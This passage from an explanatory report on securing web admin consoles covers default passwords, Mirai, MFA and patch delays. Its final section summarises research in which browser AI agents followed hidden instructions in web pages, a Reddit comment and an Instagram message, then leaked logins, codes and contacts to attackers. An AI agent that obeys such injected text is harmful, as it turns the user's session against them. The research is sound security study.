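| Nomad | Unsafe | 1,231 | 729 | 59.2% |
| Zeppelin | Unsafe | 1,033 | 82 | 7.9% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Safe since December 2016 | 9,549 | 313 | 3.3% |
| Consul | Safe | 9,447 | 190 | 2.0% |
| Kubernetes | Safe | 706,235 | 495 | 0.1% |

Docker, Hadoop, Nomad, Consul and Kubernetes are all cluster managers. The three with unsafe defaults were open on 64% of their combined hosts, and the two with safe defaults were open on 0.1% of theirs.

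Some of that gap has other causes. Cloud companies set up many Kubernetes clusters for their customers, while people who put Docker's interface on the internet may be unusually careless. The scan also left out the port Docker usually uses for encrypted connections, so 73.6% is probably too high for Docker as a whole. Even with a safe default, Kubernetes had almost as many open consoles as Hadoop, because so many more people use it.

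### Jupyter's new default

A change of default within one product is better evidence, because the software and most of its users stay the same. Jupyter Notebook started without a password until late 2016, when version 4.3 began generating a random one during installation.

Karl and colleagues call such changes to defaults "effective, but slow". Fewer than 5% of the Jupyter servers they found ran very old versions, but these made up 80% of the open ones. Taken at face value, those figures mean that more than half of the very old installations were open, compared with about 0.7% of the rest. Many old installations were still open more than four years after the fix because a new default protects only people who install the new version.

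Users also undid the change. After updating, many could no longer open notebooks they had used for years and asked for help online. The accepted answer to one such question on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, had over 80,000 views. It included a warning that its advice was "very unsafe", then explained how to remove the password completely.

The paper reports that most of the open servers ran releases from shortly after the change, which require a password unless someone turns it off. This fits the 80% figure only if "very old" includes releases from 2017. If so, the old default explains some of the open servers, and the owners of the others had turned the password off. The researchers did not ask those owners why, so although the number of views indicates how far the advice spread, we don't know how many servers were open because of it.

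A secure default is a safe setting that stays in place unless someone deliberately changes it. When an update made Jupyter require a password by default, users turned the requirement off because it locked them out of their own work and this was the quickest way back in. Fewer might have looked for a way around it if the update had shown them where to find the new password.

Written warnings are a weaker substitute for secure defaults. Nomad's documentation prominently warned that the product was not secure by default, yet 59% of the Nomad hosts in the scan were open. The scan would have missed any users who heeded the warning and kept Nomad off the internet.

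### How quickly attackers found them

To see whether attackers used these openings, Karl and colleagues put one decoy server online for each of the 18 products from 9 June to 7 July 2021. They recorded 2,195 attacks, which compromised seven of the 18. Hadoop's decoy received 1,921 of the attacks, the first within an hour. Docker followed with 132 and Jupyter Notebook with 99.

The total includes many repeat visits to the same addresses. Grouping by attacker and method gives 122 distinct attacks, and five attackers accounted for about two-thirds of the total. The intruders the researchers examined mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. One visitor to the Jupyter Lab decoy only tried to shut the server down, apparently to stop others from abusing it.

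Nobody attacked the Nomad decoy, although the scan had found more open servers for Nomad than for any other product. The study ran one decoy per product for four weeks, so this is weak evidence of how safe an open Nomad server would be over a year.

Owners reacted much more slowly than attackers. After four weeks, more than half of the 4,221 open hosts were still open, and 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall. Only 139 had stayed online with the problem fixed, and attackers may have secured some of those themselves by finishing an installation and locking the owner out. Commercial security scanners would not have alerted many of the owners. Of two leading scanners tested, one detected five of the 18 openings and the other detected three. The second took so long that intruders broke into several decoys while it was still running.

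An open console can also give intruders a way into systems that do require a login. In 2018 the security firm RedLock reported that Tesla had left a Kubernetes dashboard on the internet without a password, and that intruders were using the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency. The cluster held access keys for Tesla's account with Amazon's cloud service, where the company stored data from its cars. Programs use such keys to log in unattended, so an intruder who finds one needs neither the account holder's password nor their phone. Tesla said it fixed the problem within hours and that only its own test cars seemed to be affected.

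### Default passwords

A default password is little better than none if the manufacturer has published it. CISA's *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet* warns that attackers can easily find and access systems that share a default password.

Cui and Stolfo (2010), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*, measured how many such systems there were. Their scanner covered 3.2 billion internet addresses and identified each device's model from its greeting or web page. It then tried the publicly known factory login for that model, with no further guessing. Of the 3,912,574 devices it recognised, 540,435 accepted the login:

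540,435 ÷ 3,912,574 ≈ 0.138

The share of vulnerable devices was 2% for business network equipment, 8% for home networking devices, 27% for equipment that internet providers issue to customers, and 55% for video-conferencing units. More than half of the vulnerable devices, over 300,000, were in the networks of two Asian internet providers, which could have fixed them because they managed them centrally.

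About four months later the researchers retested 102,896 of the vulnerable devices. They could still reach 54,429, and 52,661 of those (96.75%) still accepted the factory login. That percentage excludes the 47% of retested devices that were no longer reachable at their old addresses, perhaps because the owner had closed them off or the provider had assigned a new address. The researchers could confirm a new password on fewer than 2% of the devices they retested.

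Such scans are controversial because testing a default password means logging in to a stranger's device. Cui and Stolfo took care to disturb nobody and argued that their work served the public. Karl and colleagues left default passwords out of their study partly because they saw no ethical way to test them. This reluctance makes it harder to find out whether default passwords have become less common since 2010.

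Mirai, the malware behind the 2016 floods of junk traffic, spread through default passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) found that it infected 600,000 devices at its peak. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, and about 100,000 infections remained at the end of February 2017.

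Mirai first spread through telnet, as the Carna botnet had. After its source code became public, criminals adapted it to other services. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2018, default passwords on web interfaces had become the main way it infected devices.

### The Mirai clean-up trial

Çetin and colleagues also tested what makes owners remove Mirai. They worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers and received daily reports of infected addresses. The provider could quarantine a customer's connection, which blocked all but 41 websites and redirected the browser to a page about the infection. The page had instructions to disconnect or restart devices, change passwords and reset the router.

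The study followed 220 infected customers of the provider's main brand. The first 97 all went into quarantine, so there was nobody to compare them with. The researchers then randomly assigned another 123 to quarantine with clearer instructions, to an email with the same instructions, or to a control group that received no notice for 14 days. They also tracked infected customers of the provider's budget brand and business service, who received no notices.

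| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Randomised: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Randomised: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Not randomised: quarantine | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Not randomised: budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Not randomised: business service, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

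Without the control group, the provider could have announced that emails cleaned up 77% of infections. But 74% of infections disappeared without any notice, so the emails made no measurable difference. Quarantine did help, though by much less than 92% suggests:

0.92 − 0.74 = 0.18

In a group of 40, that is about seven more customers with clean devices after two weeks. Quarantine cleaned up roughly two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise have lasted.

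These groups are small, so the true benefit of quarantine could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points, by a standard approximation. For email, the range is from about 15 points worse than no notice to 21 points better, so the trial does not prove that emails are useless.

Many infections ended on their own, partly because Mirai ran only in a device's memory and a restart removed it. About 37% of infections in the control group disappeared within an hour. Business customers probably restart their equipment less often, which would explain their lower rate.

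Only five of the 97 customers in the first group showed signs of reinfection over the next five months, even though a restart leaves the factory password in place. In the researchers' laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within 48 minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the low reinfection rate among customers. Some may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router in a way that hid the device from the internet.

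The trial measured infections rather than password changes. It counted a customer as "clean" if their address stopped appearing in three sources of infection data and did not reappear for a further three weeks. Of the 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the notice, only 22 said they had changed a password. In messages to the provider, about a third of the quarantined customers mentioned running antivirus software on their PC, which cannot clean a camera or a video recorder.

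Some quarantined customers could not work while their connection was blocked, and a few threatened to leave the provider. Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers would adopt quarantine, because the provider pays for it and most of the benefit goes to the websites that the infected devices would have attacked.

### Laws against shared factory passwords

Several governments have made manufacturers responsible instead. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2020, covers devices that people can log in to from outside the local network. Each device must have a unique password or make the user set a new one before first use, according to Winston & Strawn's *California passes first state law requiring manufacturers to secure internet connected devices*. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so buyers cannot sue under it.

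Britain's rules, in force since 29 April 2024, ban universal default passwords and easily guessable ones, as the government's guidance, *Regulations*, explains. They also require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and a minimum period for security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Australia has a similar ban in effect, although Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw (2026), in *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*, describe awareness among businesses as mixed.

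The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access. It does not mention passwords directly, according to *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for household devices. The Act's main requirements are due to apply from December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of their effect.

The best figures on compliance come from a survey for the UK's technology ministry, done just before the law took effect. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) found that 17 of 33 manufacturers already met the password rule for all their products. Excluding the roughly six that said the rule did not apply to them, the share was about 63%. Most expected to comply by the deadline. But the researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and some of those they reached declined to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting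 a breach, so the true rate was probably lower.

The testing company SafeShark later said that 92 of 124 products had failed the British rules, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. But the failures the article describes concern missing information on manufacturers' websites, not passwords. SafeShark also has a commercial interest in showing that products need testing.

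There is little sign that the British regulator is enforcing the law on passwords. It resolved more than 14,000 cases of all kinds in 2025–26, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026). The law firm's summary covers tumble dryers, play sand and skin-lightening creams, but mentions no case about a default password. In August 2026 the government was still collecting businesses' views for its interim review of the law (TechWorks, *UK DDCMS*, 2026).

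Default passwords seem to be less common in newer products. *Am I Just Dumb?* cites a survey of 170 device manuals, 4.7% of which documented a default password. None of the six devices in the study's own sample had a shared default password, and the one camera among them kept its local account disabled until the owner created a password.

The difference between 4.7% and Cui and Stolfo's 13.8% does not measure the laws' effect, because the first figure describes manuals and the second describes devices on the internet. Manufacturers may also have changed their practice because of Mirai's notoriety. The laws do nothing for devices people already own, which can stay in use for many years. A fair test would count shared passwords on devices of different ages, in places with and without such a law.

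### One stolen or guessed password

Laws against default passwords do not cover single-factor logins, where the owner has chosen a password but the console requires nothing else. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker used such logins to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The attacker searched the internet for management pages and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no use of software flaws in the firewalls.

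The attacker copied each firewall's configuration, which included the passwords of staff who used its VPN. Those passwords gave access to the company's internal network. At several organisations, the attacker obtained complete databases of login details and then targeted the backup servers, a common step before ransomware.

Amazon describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skills, who used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write most of the tools. Amazon had unusually good evidence because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a public server. Amazon concluded that such a campaign would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

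The first stage of the attack did not require AI, as the Carna botnet showed in 2012. AI probably helped this attacker more in the later stages, inside the victims' networks, but even there most attempts failed against systems with current updates and closed ports. The attacker then moved on to easier victims.

### What a second factor prevents

A factor is a kind of proof of identity, such as something the user knows (a password) or has (a phone or a security key). A multi-factor login requires at least two kinds, so the FortiGate attacker could not have logged in with guessed passwords alone.

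Microsoft's *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* estimated the benefit from business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. It found that a second factor reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. If 1,000 accounts would have fallen to attackers without a second factor, the number with one would be

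1,000 × (1 − 0.9922) ≈ 8

or, if their passwords had leaked,

1,000 × (1 − 0.9856) ≈ 14

The study also reports that over 99.99% of accounts with a second factor stayed secure during the investigation. On its own, that figure has the same weakness as the 77% for Mirai emails, because most accounts without a second factor stayed secure too. If fewer than 0.01% of protected accounts were compromised, and their risk was 0.78% of the usual one, then the rate without a second factor was below

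0.0001 ÷ 0.0078 ≈ 0.013

or 1.3%. The reduction in risk is the more useful number because it includes a comparison.

Unlike the Mirai trial, this comparison was not randomized. Companies that switch on a second factor may also have better passwords and watch their accounts more closely, which would exaggerate the effect, but greater care alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Microsoft tells customers that a second factor "can block more than 99.2% of account compromise attacks", but the study compared risks to accounts and did not count blocked attacks.

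### Cloud providers make it compulsory

Few customers choose a second factor when it is optional, so the three largest cloud providers have begun to require one. Microsoft announced its rule for Azure in August 2024. The first phase covered logins to web consoles, including the Azure portal and the Entra and Intune admin centres. It began that October and was complete by March 2025, according to Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025). Microsoft (2026) set 9 February 2026 as the date from which every user of the Microsoft 365 admin centre would need a second factor.

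The second phase extends the rule to command-line tools and other programs that manage Azure without the web console. Otherwise, a thief with a password could use one of those instead. Microsoft's *Enable multifactor authentication for your Azure tenant by October 1, 2025* announced that enforcement would begin gradually on that date and that customers could postpone it until July 2026. In March 2026, one customer reported that the command-line tools still did not require a second factor (AzureTest04, 2026, *Question About Azure MFA Phase 2 Enforcement Behavior*).

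Amazon's rule is narrower and covers only the root user, the original login that has full control of an account. It took effect in stages, starting in 2024, and by June 2025 it applied to every type of account. Customers decide whether their other users need a second factor. Google announced in November 2024 that it would require a second factor from all Google Cloud users in stages by the end of 2025, starting with those who log in with a password and ending with those who log in through their employer's system.

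Microsoft's phased rollout could provide the comparison its study lacked, between break-ins at customers already under the rule and break-ins at similar customers still waiting for it.

### After the login

A second factor protects only the login. Suppose Maria's firewall requires her password and a code from her phone. Once she has entered both, the firewall accepts her later requests on the basis of her session cookie alone.

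Malicious software on her computer could copy the cookie and send it to an attacker, who could use it without her phone until the session ends. A fake login page could pass her password and code to the real console as she types them, then keep the cookie that comes back. Security keys and passkeys prevent this second attack because they respond only to the site where she registered them, but they do not stop someone from copying the cookie after she logs in.

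A second factor also doesn't stop another site from forging a request in Maria's session, because she has already passed the check. The same applies to requests from a browser agent she lets work in that session. The firewall could ask for the code again before it saves a new rule, or end sessions after a few minutes without activity. Each extra prompt would also interrupt Maria's own work, and some Jupyter users have turned off logins that got in their way.

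## Updates: who installs the fix, and how fast

A second factor does not stop an authentication bypass. Only a software change removes the flaw, and that change often passes through three organisations before it protects a device like Maria's firewall.

Maria's firewall contains software from outside projects. Its console might run on PHP, a programming language for web pages. When someone finds a flaw in PHP, the PHP project fixes it and publishes a new version. The firewall's maker then has to build the fix into its own software, test the result and release an update. Maria still has to install that update, and she may wait until the weekend if it means restarting the firewall and disconnecting the office. Attackers can start as soon as the new version of PHP is out, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

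Fixes get held up in different places:

| Console | Who releases the fix | Who installs it | Where it tends to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | The maker | The owner, the internet provider or the router itself | With the owner, or forever if support has ended |
| Firewall or other network equipment | The maker, often after an outside project | The organisation's administrators | With the maker if the flaw is in an outside component, then with the administrators |
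| Content management system | The core project, or the author of a plugin (add-on) | The site itself, its hosting company or its owner | With the owner, especially for plugins |
| Cloud console | The provider | The provider | Inside the provider, as customers have nothing to install |

### WordPress updates itself

WordPress removed most of the owner's role in installing updates in October 2013. Since version 3.7, a site can install minor releases, which include security fixes, in the background without asking anyone. Owners can turn this off.

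In 2017, a flaw in WordPress 4.7.0 and 4.7.1 let strangers rewrite a site's posts without logging in. WordPress released the fix on 26 January but did not mention the flaw until 1 February, which gave automatic updates six days to spread. After that, attackers defaced a very large number of pages. Sites with working automatic updates already had the fix, so the victims were sites where someone had turned the updates off or where they had failed.

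The next serious test came in July 2026 with a pair of flaws known as wp2shell. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw in nearly a decade that let attackers run code through the WordPress core without a login. WordPress released fixes on 17 July and forced automatic updates on the affected versions. This time, Wordfence saw the first probes the same evening, and UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* puts the gap at ninety minutes. Three days later, NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137 affecting WordPress* (2026) confirmed that attackers were using both flaws.

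Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attacks, but Wordfence expects that most of the targeted sites were no longer vulnerable because of the forced updates. Patchstack, another security firm, blocked about 65,000 attacks from more than 1,500 internet addresses. Its protection is active only on sites that still run a vulnerable version, so its smaller count is better evidence that the updates had missed some sites.

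It is less clear which sites the forced updates missed. *Wp2shell y la actualización forzada* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some of a Spanish web consultant's clients got the new version overnight even though they had turned automatic updates off. The web design firm Nebula Design warned that some hosting setups block forced updates completely, as do some sites whose developers deploy all code from a central archive. At the Japanese hosting company Xserver, some customers' sites were still vulnerable two weeks later. *エックスサーバー、wp2shell対応で顧客のWordPressを更新* (山本, 2026) reports that Xserver updated them itself around 31 July but announced this only on 24 August. By then WordPress had put out three more releases.

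That autumn, *20i finds 88% of WordPress sites running outdated software as attacks rise* (Rijo, 2026) reported a much gloomier figure, from an analysis of 44 million sites by the hosting company 20i. The 88% is a poor guide to how many sites an attacker could break into, because a site can be behind the latest release and still have the latest security fixes. WordPress repaired wp2shell in three release lines at once, so in July a site on version 6.9.5 was "outdated" compared with 7.0.2 but had the same protection. Versions before 6.8 never had the flaws.

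### Why plugins lag behind

Most WordPress flaws are in plugins, and WordPress does not update those automatically unless the owner chooses it for each one. In May 2026 the developers of Burst Statistics, a plugin on about 200,000 sites, fixed an authentication bypass. Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Draws 7,400 Attacks in 24 Hours* reports that an estimated 115,000 sites still ran a vulnerable version when attacks began:

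115,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.58

The default is probably the main reason, but there are others. One team maintains the WordPress core, while thousands of authors write plugins, some of them alone and in their spare time. A plugin update is more likely to clash with something else on the site, because no author can test it against every combination of other plugins. An owner whose shop once stopped taking orders after an update has a good reason to check the next one before installing it. Some authors have abandoned their plugins, so there will be no update to install.

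### Home routers and the end of support

Few owners of home routers think about updates. On many models, the owner has to open the settings page and look for a new version, and nothing prompts them to because an outdated router seems to work fine. Some newer routers update themselves, and some internet providers update the ones they supply.

Once a manufacturer ends support for a device, even a careful owner can't get a fix. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into unsupported routers and selling access to them, so that buyers could hide their traffic behind someone else's home connection. It advised owners to replace the router, or at least to switch off remote administration and restart it. British law requires manufacturers to publish support periods, which help buyers compare models but don't protect routers people already own.

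Official warnings in 2026 focused more on organisations than households. In July, security agencies jointly urged critical infrastructure operators to secure their routers against a Russian government campaign (Bosch, 2026, *Russian State-Backed Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers in Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn*).

Even routers that still receive updates can be attacked before a fix is available. On 2 September 2026, attackers began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MikroTik routers. The flaw was in SSH, the routers' text-based remote login, rather than the web console. Four days later, Paganini (2026), in *Your MikroTik Router May Already Be Compromised*, told owners to install the fix at once and check their logs. Even owners who updated on the first possible day needed to check for intruders, since attackers could have broken in before then.

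### PHP2Shell: waiting for the maker

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that let attackers run code on a web server without logging in. Details leaked on 20 October 2026, before the planned announcement, and the PHP project released an emergency fix the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026). People who ran their own web servers could install the fix immediately, but firewall owners had to wait for the manufacturer's version.

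On 28 October, Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on PAN-OS management pages exposed to the internet. Dream, a security firm that worked with the company on the investigation, found that the attacker had gained root access (full control of the operating system) on 24 firewalls and one management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports that two of these systems belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

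Twenty-five is a small number for a flaw in such widespread software. The Hacker News explains that the flaws are hard to exploit reliably on ordinary servers, but that appliances such as firewalls are easier targets. Every appliance on a given version runs identical code, which an attacker can study beforehand. PAN-OS also contained two versions of PHP that the PHP project no longer supported. A maker in that position usually has to adapt the fix to the old code or move the whole product to a newer version, and both take time.

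The security firm Eclypsium has counted how often this kind of dependence matters. Its InfraTrust Pulse report for November, as ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) summarises it, covers 373 advisories that 23 makers of infrastructure published between 15 October and 19 November. Of these, 38 fixed flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and 33 of the 38 concerned outside components, mainly PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH:

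33 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.87

The 87% is a share of advisories, not of flaws. A flaw in PHP can lead to an advisory from every maker that uses PHP, while a flaw in one maker's own code usually leads to one. PHP2Shell became public in the first week of the count, so I would not expect so high a share in an ordinary month. The figure is more useful as a sign of how many separate repairs one upstream flaw can require.

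Some vendors were slow to fix their products. On 20 November, 30 days after the PHP project released its own fix, ThreatRoundup still listed partial or missing fixes for products from Fortinet, Juniper, Lenovo, HPE, Netgear, HP and Siemens. An administrator with one of these products could restrict access to its console, but had no complete update to install.

### CISA's deadlines

Administrators also have more updates than they can install at once, so they have to choose which to install first. In 2024 organisations fully fixed 38% of the vulnerabilities that Verizon tracks, and in 2025 they fixed a smaller share, according to the security company Tenable. A US government directive now sets the order in which federal civilian agencies install updates.

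That directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), combines four factors: exposure, presence on CISA's list, automation and the attacker's degree of control. CISA publishes its answers on the last three for every CVE number, and the agency has to work out for itself whether the device is exposed. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

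| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |
| On the list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Not on the list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not on the list, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

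The "check" is a forensic examination to find out whether an intruder has already broken in. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy notes that a deadline can change if circumstances change, for instance if the agency takes the device off the internet.

Suppose Maria worked for a federal agency and her firewall had an authentication bypass that attackers could automate and use to take total control. If the console were exposed to the internet, the directive would give her three days to install the fix. If she closed it to the internet before anyone had used the flaw, she would have 60 days. Once the flaw was on CISA's list, closing the console would no longer extend her deadline, and she would also have to look for intruders.

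Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use. It is therefore too soon to know whether the deadlines work. FedRAMP will apply matching rules to cloud providers from the same date, with a grace period until March 2027. Its rules are stricter in that a provider must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't.

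*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. That gap matters in cases like PHP2Shell, because a deadline for agencies can't speed up a maker that hasn't finished its fix. But three days is slow compared with the attacks on wp2shell, which began within hours.

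A deadline also depends on honest and accurate reporting. In November 2025, according to the training organisation SANS, CISA found that agencies had marked some Cisco firewalls as "patched" but had updated them to a version that was still vulnerable.

### Should consoles update themselves?

The best evidence for automatic updates comes from WordPress. After the forced update against wp2shell, Wordfence expected that most sites were no longer vulnerable, whereas more than half of the sites with the Burst Statistics plugin were still vulnerable when attacks on the plugin began. The comparison is rough because Wordfence did not give a count, the two cases involve different software, and WordPress does not usually force core updates. It would be fairer to compare sites with the same plugin, some with automatic updates and some without, although careful owners might be more likely to turn the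 updates on.

Automatic updates can install a faulty release. In February 2018, WordPress 4.9.3 installed itself on sites and contained a bug that stopped automatic updates from working, so owners had to install the next release by hand. A similar mistake in a firewall update could cut off a hospital's network access. Makers can limit the damage by updating a few devices first and pausing if something breaks, but the delay gives attackers more time to exploit the devices that haven't been updated.

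A hijacked update is worse. In 2020 attackers hid their own code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and around 18,000 customers installed it. Manual updates would not have helped much, because the malicious code stayed hidden for months, and a customer who tested each update for a week would probably have installed it too. But automatic updates make such an attack spread faster, since an attacker who controls the maker's update system could reach almost every device within a day.

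For a home router or a small website, automatic updates seem clearly worth these risks. Hardly anyone will check for updates by hand, and attacks on known flaws are far more common than hijacked updates. A company with network staff has a better case for delaying an update to test it, provided its consoles are off the internet in the meantime.

Even a timely update doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. According to UT Austin RSOC, the security firm watchTowr counted more than 100 administrator accounts that wp2shell attackers had created on its decoy sites. On a real site, such an account would survive the fix. An update also doesn't close a console that its maker left open by default, as Nomad's was.

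## Agents that act in the user's session

A fully updated firewall whose console is not exposed to the internet still acts on requests sent in Maria's session, including those from a browser agent she allows to use that session.

Suppose her supplier moves to a new office. Maria asks the agent to find the supplier's new internet address on its support page and put it in the firewall rule. The agent works in a loop:

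1. **Read.** The agent's software sends a language model Maria's request and the content of the current page, as text or as a screenshot.
2. **Choose.** The model returns an action, such as opening a page, clicking a button or typing into a field.
3. **Act.** The browser performs the action in Maria's session and attaches her cookies, as if she had done it herself.

The loop then starts again with whatever page the action produced, until the task is finished.

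The model chooses an action, and the browser then carries it out with Maria's authority. Everything the model has read can influence its choice, including text that a stranger put on the support page. Nothing in the basic loop checks that Maria wanted the action, so the agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

### Seven browsers in early 2026

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI assistants to find out how much protection remains if a prompt injection succeeds. They put test pages on two domains, embedded some inside others, and asked each assistant for summaries and simple actions. The pages contained harmless facts about which animals someone called Alice liked. If an answer included an animal from the other domain, the assistant had read across origins.

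| Browser | Reads embedded pages from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
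| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four products that read embedded pages from other origins could also type into pages, so they had a way to pass on what they read. Copilot read other tabs freely but could not fill in a form. All seven products saw pages as the logged-in user sees them. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Only Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts inside pages, because it is a browser extension with access to every site.

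The researchers demonstrated data theft with Atlas in Agent Mode. Their hostile page embedded a page from another domain, and the agent copied content from the embedded page into a form that sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page taking content from the page around it. In practice, the embedded page could be an advertisement.

Older defences still help against the first version, which works only if the sensitive site lets other sites embed it and its cookies work inside their pages. The anti-clickjacking header prevents the embedding, and SameSite's Lax setting withholds the cookies. Neither defence helps against a hostile advertisement inside a page that the user opened directly.

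Gemini, Claude and Comet had the abilities the attack needs, but the researchers had no prompt injection that worked on them. In a simple test, the researchers asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied and the other three refused. This test was easier than a real attack because the user told the agent to obey the page, but a skilled attacker would try harder than the researchers did. The study therefore shows what a successful injection could reach in each product, but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

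The same abilities would let a hostile page get the agent to fill in and submit a form on another site, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner call cross-origin action forgery. They tried this with Claude for Chrome, again without a working injection.

A different attack works without injection. Some assistants combine what they have read on different sites in their memory of past chats. When the researchers asked Comet about Alice near the end of their tests, it listed seven animals from earlier pages and conversations. A false phone number from a fake bank page could reappear later in the same way, with no indication of its source.

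The researchers gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic did not respond. According to the paper, Perplexity did not respond either, but the University of Washington, where the researchers work, says that Perplexity declined the report. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a full prompt injection attack. The tests did not include one, but their purpose was to examine what happens once an injection succeeds, and OpenAI has acknowledged that models cannot be perfectly protected against injections.

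The products changed during the study. In late January, Google gave Gemini the ability to type into pages, and between the early and final tests, Atlas in ordinary mode stopped including embedded pages in its summaries. The table describes the versions available in those few weeks. In April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users to be cautious with all such features, especially Claude for Chrome, because it could run scripts. They considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer, mainly because their assistants could do less.

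### A Reddit comment and an Instagram message

An attacker may not need their own website. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes an attack on Comet that started with hidden instructions in a Reddit comment. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but Comet looked up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in their Gmail account and posted both as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The code gave no protection because Comet could open the mailbox it was sent to.

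Perplexity released a first fix within two days of the report, but Chaikin and Sahib found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the problem was solved. After publishing their findings a week later, they discovered that it was not. They had a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Brave, which competes with Perplexity and was developing its own agent. But they published a detailed account that Perplexity could check.

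Brave then looked at other products and concluded that the problem is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers", as quoted by Willison in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's own website, reports that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. Even so, Atlas was the only browser that followed the page's instructions in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test.

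The security firm Trail of Bits examined several more browsers and published its results in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* does not name them, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Its attacks include close relatives of those in earlier sections:

- A hostile page had the agent fetch private information from a site where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker. This worked because the agents reused the browser's cookies for their own requests.
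- A hostile page had the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, much like the login CSRF that Barth and colleagues described in 2008.
- An attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instructions in the message and gave away names of contacts or parts of other messages.

The first of these can expose more than ordinary CSRF, although Trail of Bits calls it "functionally identical to a CSRF attack". The same-origin policy prevents a CSRF attacker from reading the site's reply, but an agent can read the reply and pass it to the attacker.

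Trail of Bits explains the attacks by tracing how data moves between the agent's chat, the company that runs the model, the sites a user visits and the rest of the internet. The serious attacks needed hostile text to mislead the agent, private data in its chat to leak, and a way to send that data out. The firm also found that many of these browsers were weeks or months behind on security fixes for Chromium, the software they are built on, so an attacker who misleads the agent might also be able to exploit the browser itself.

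These were researchers' demonstrations, as Zeller and Felten's were in 2008, and they don't indicate how often criminals use such attacks.

### The argument from CSRF

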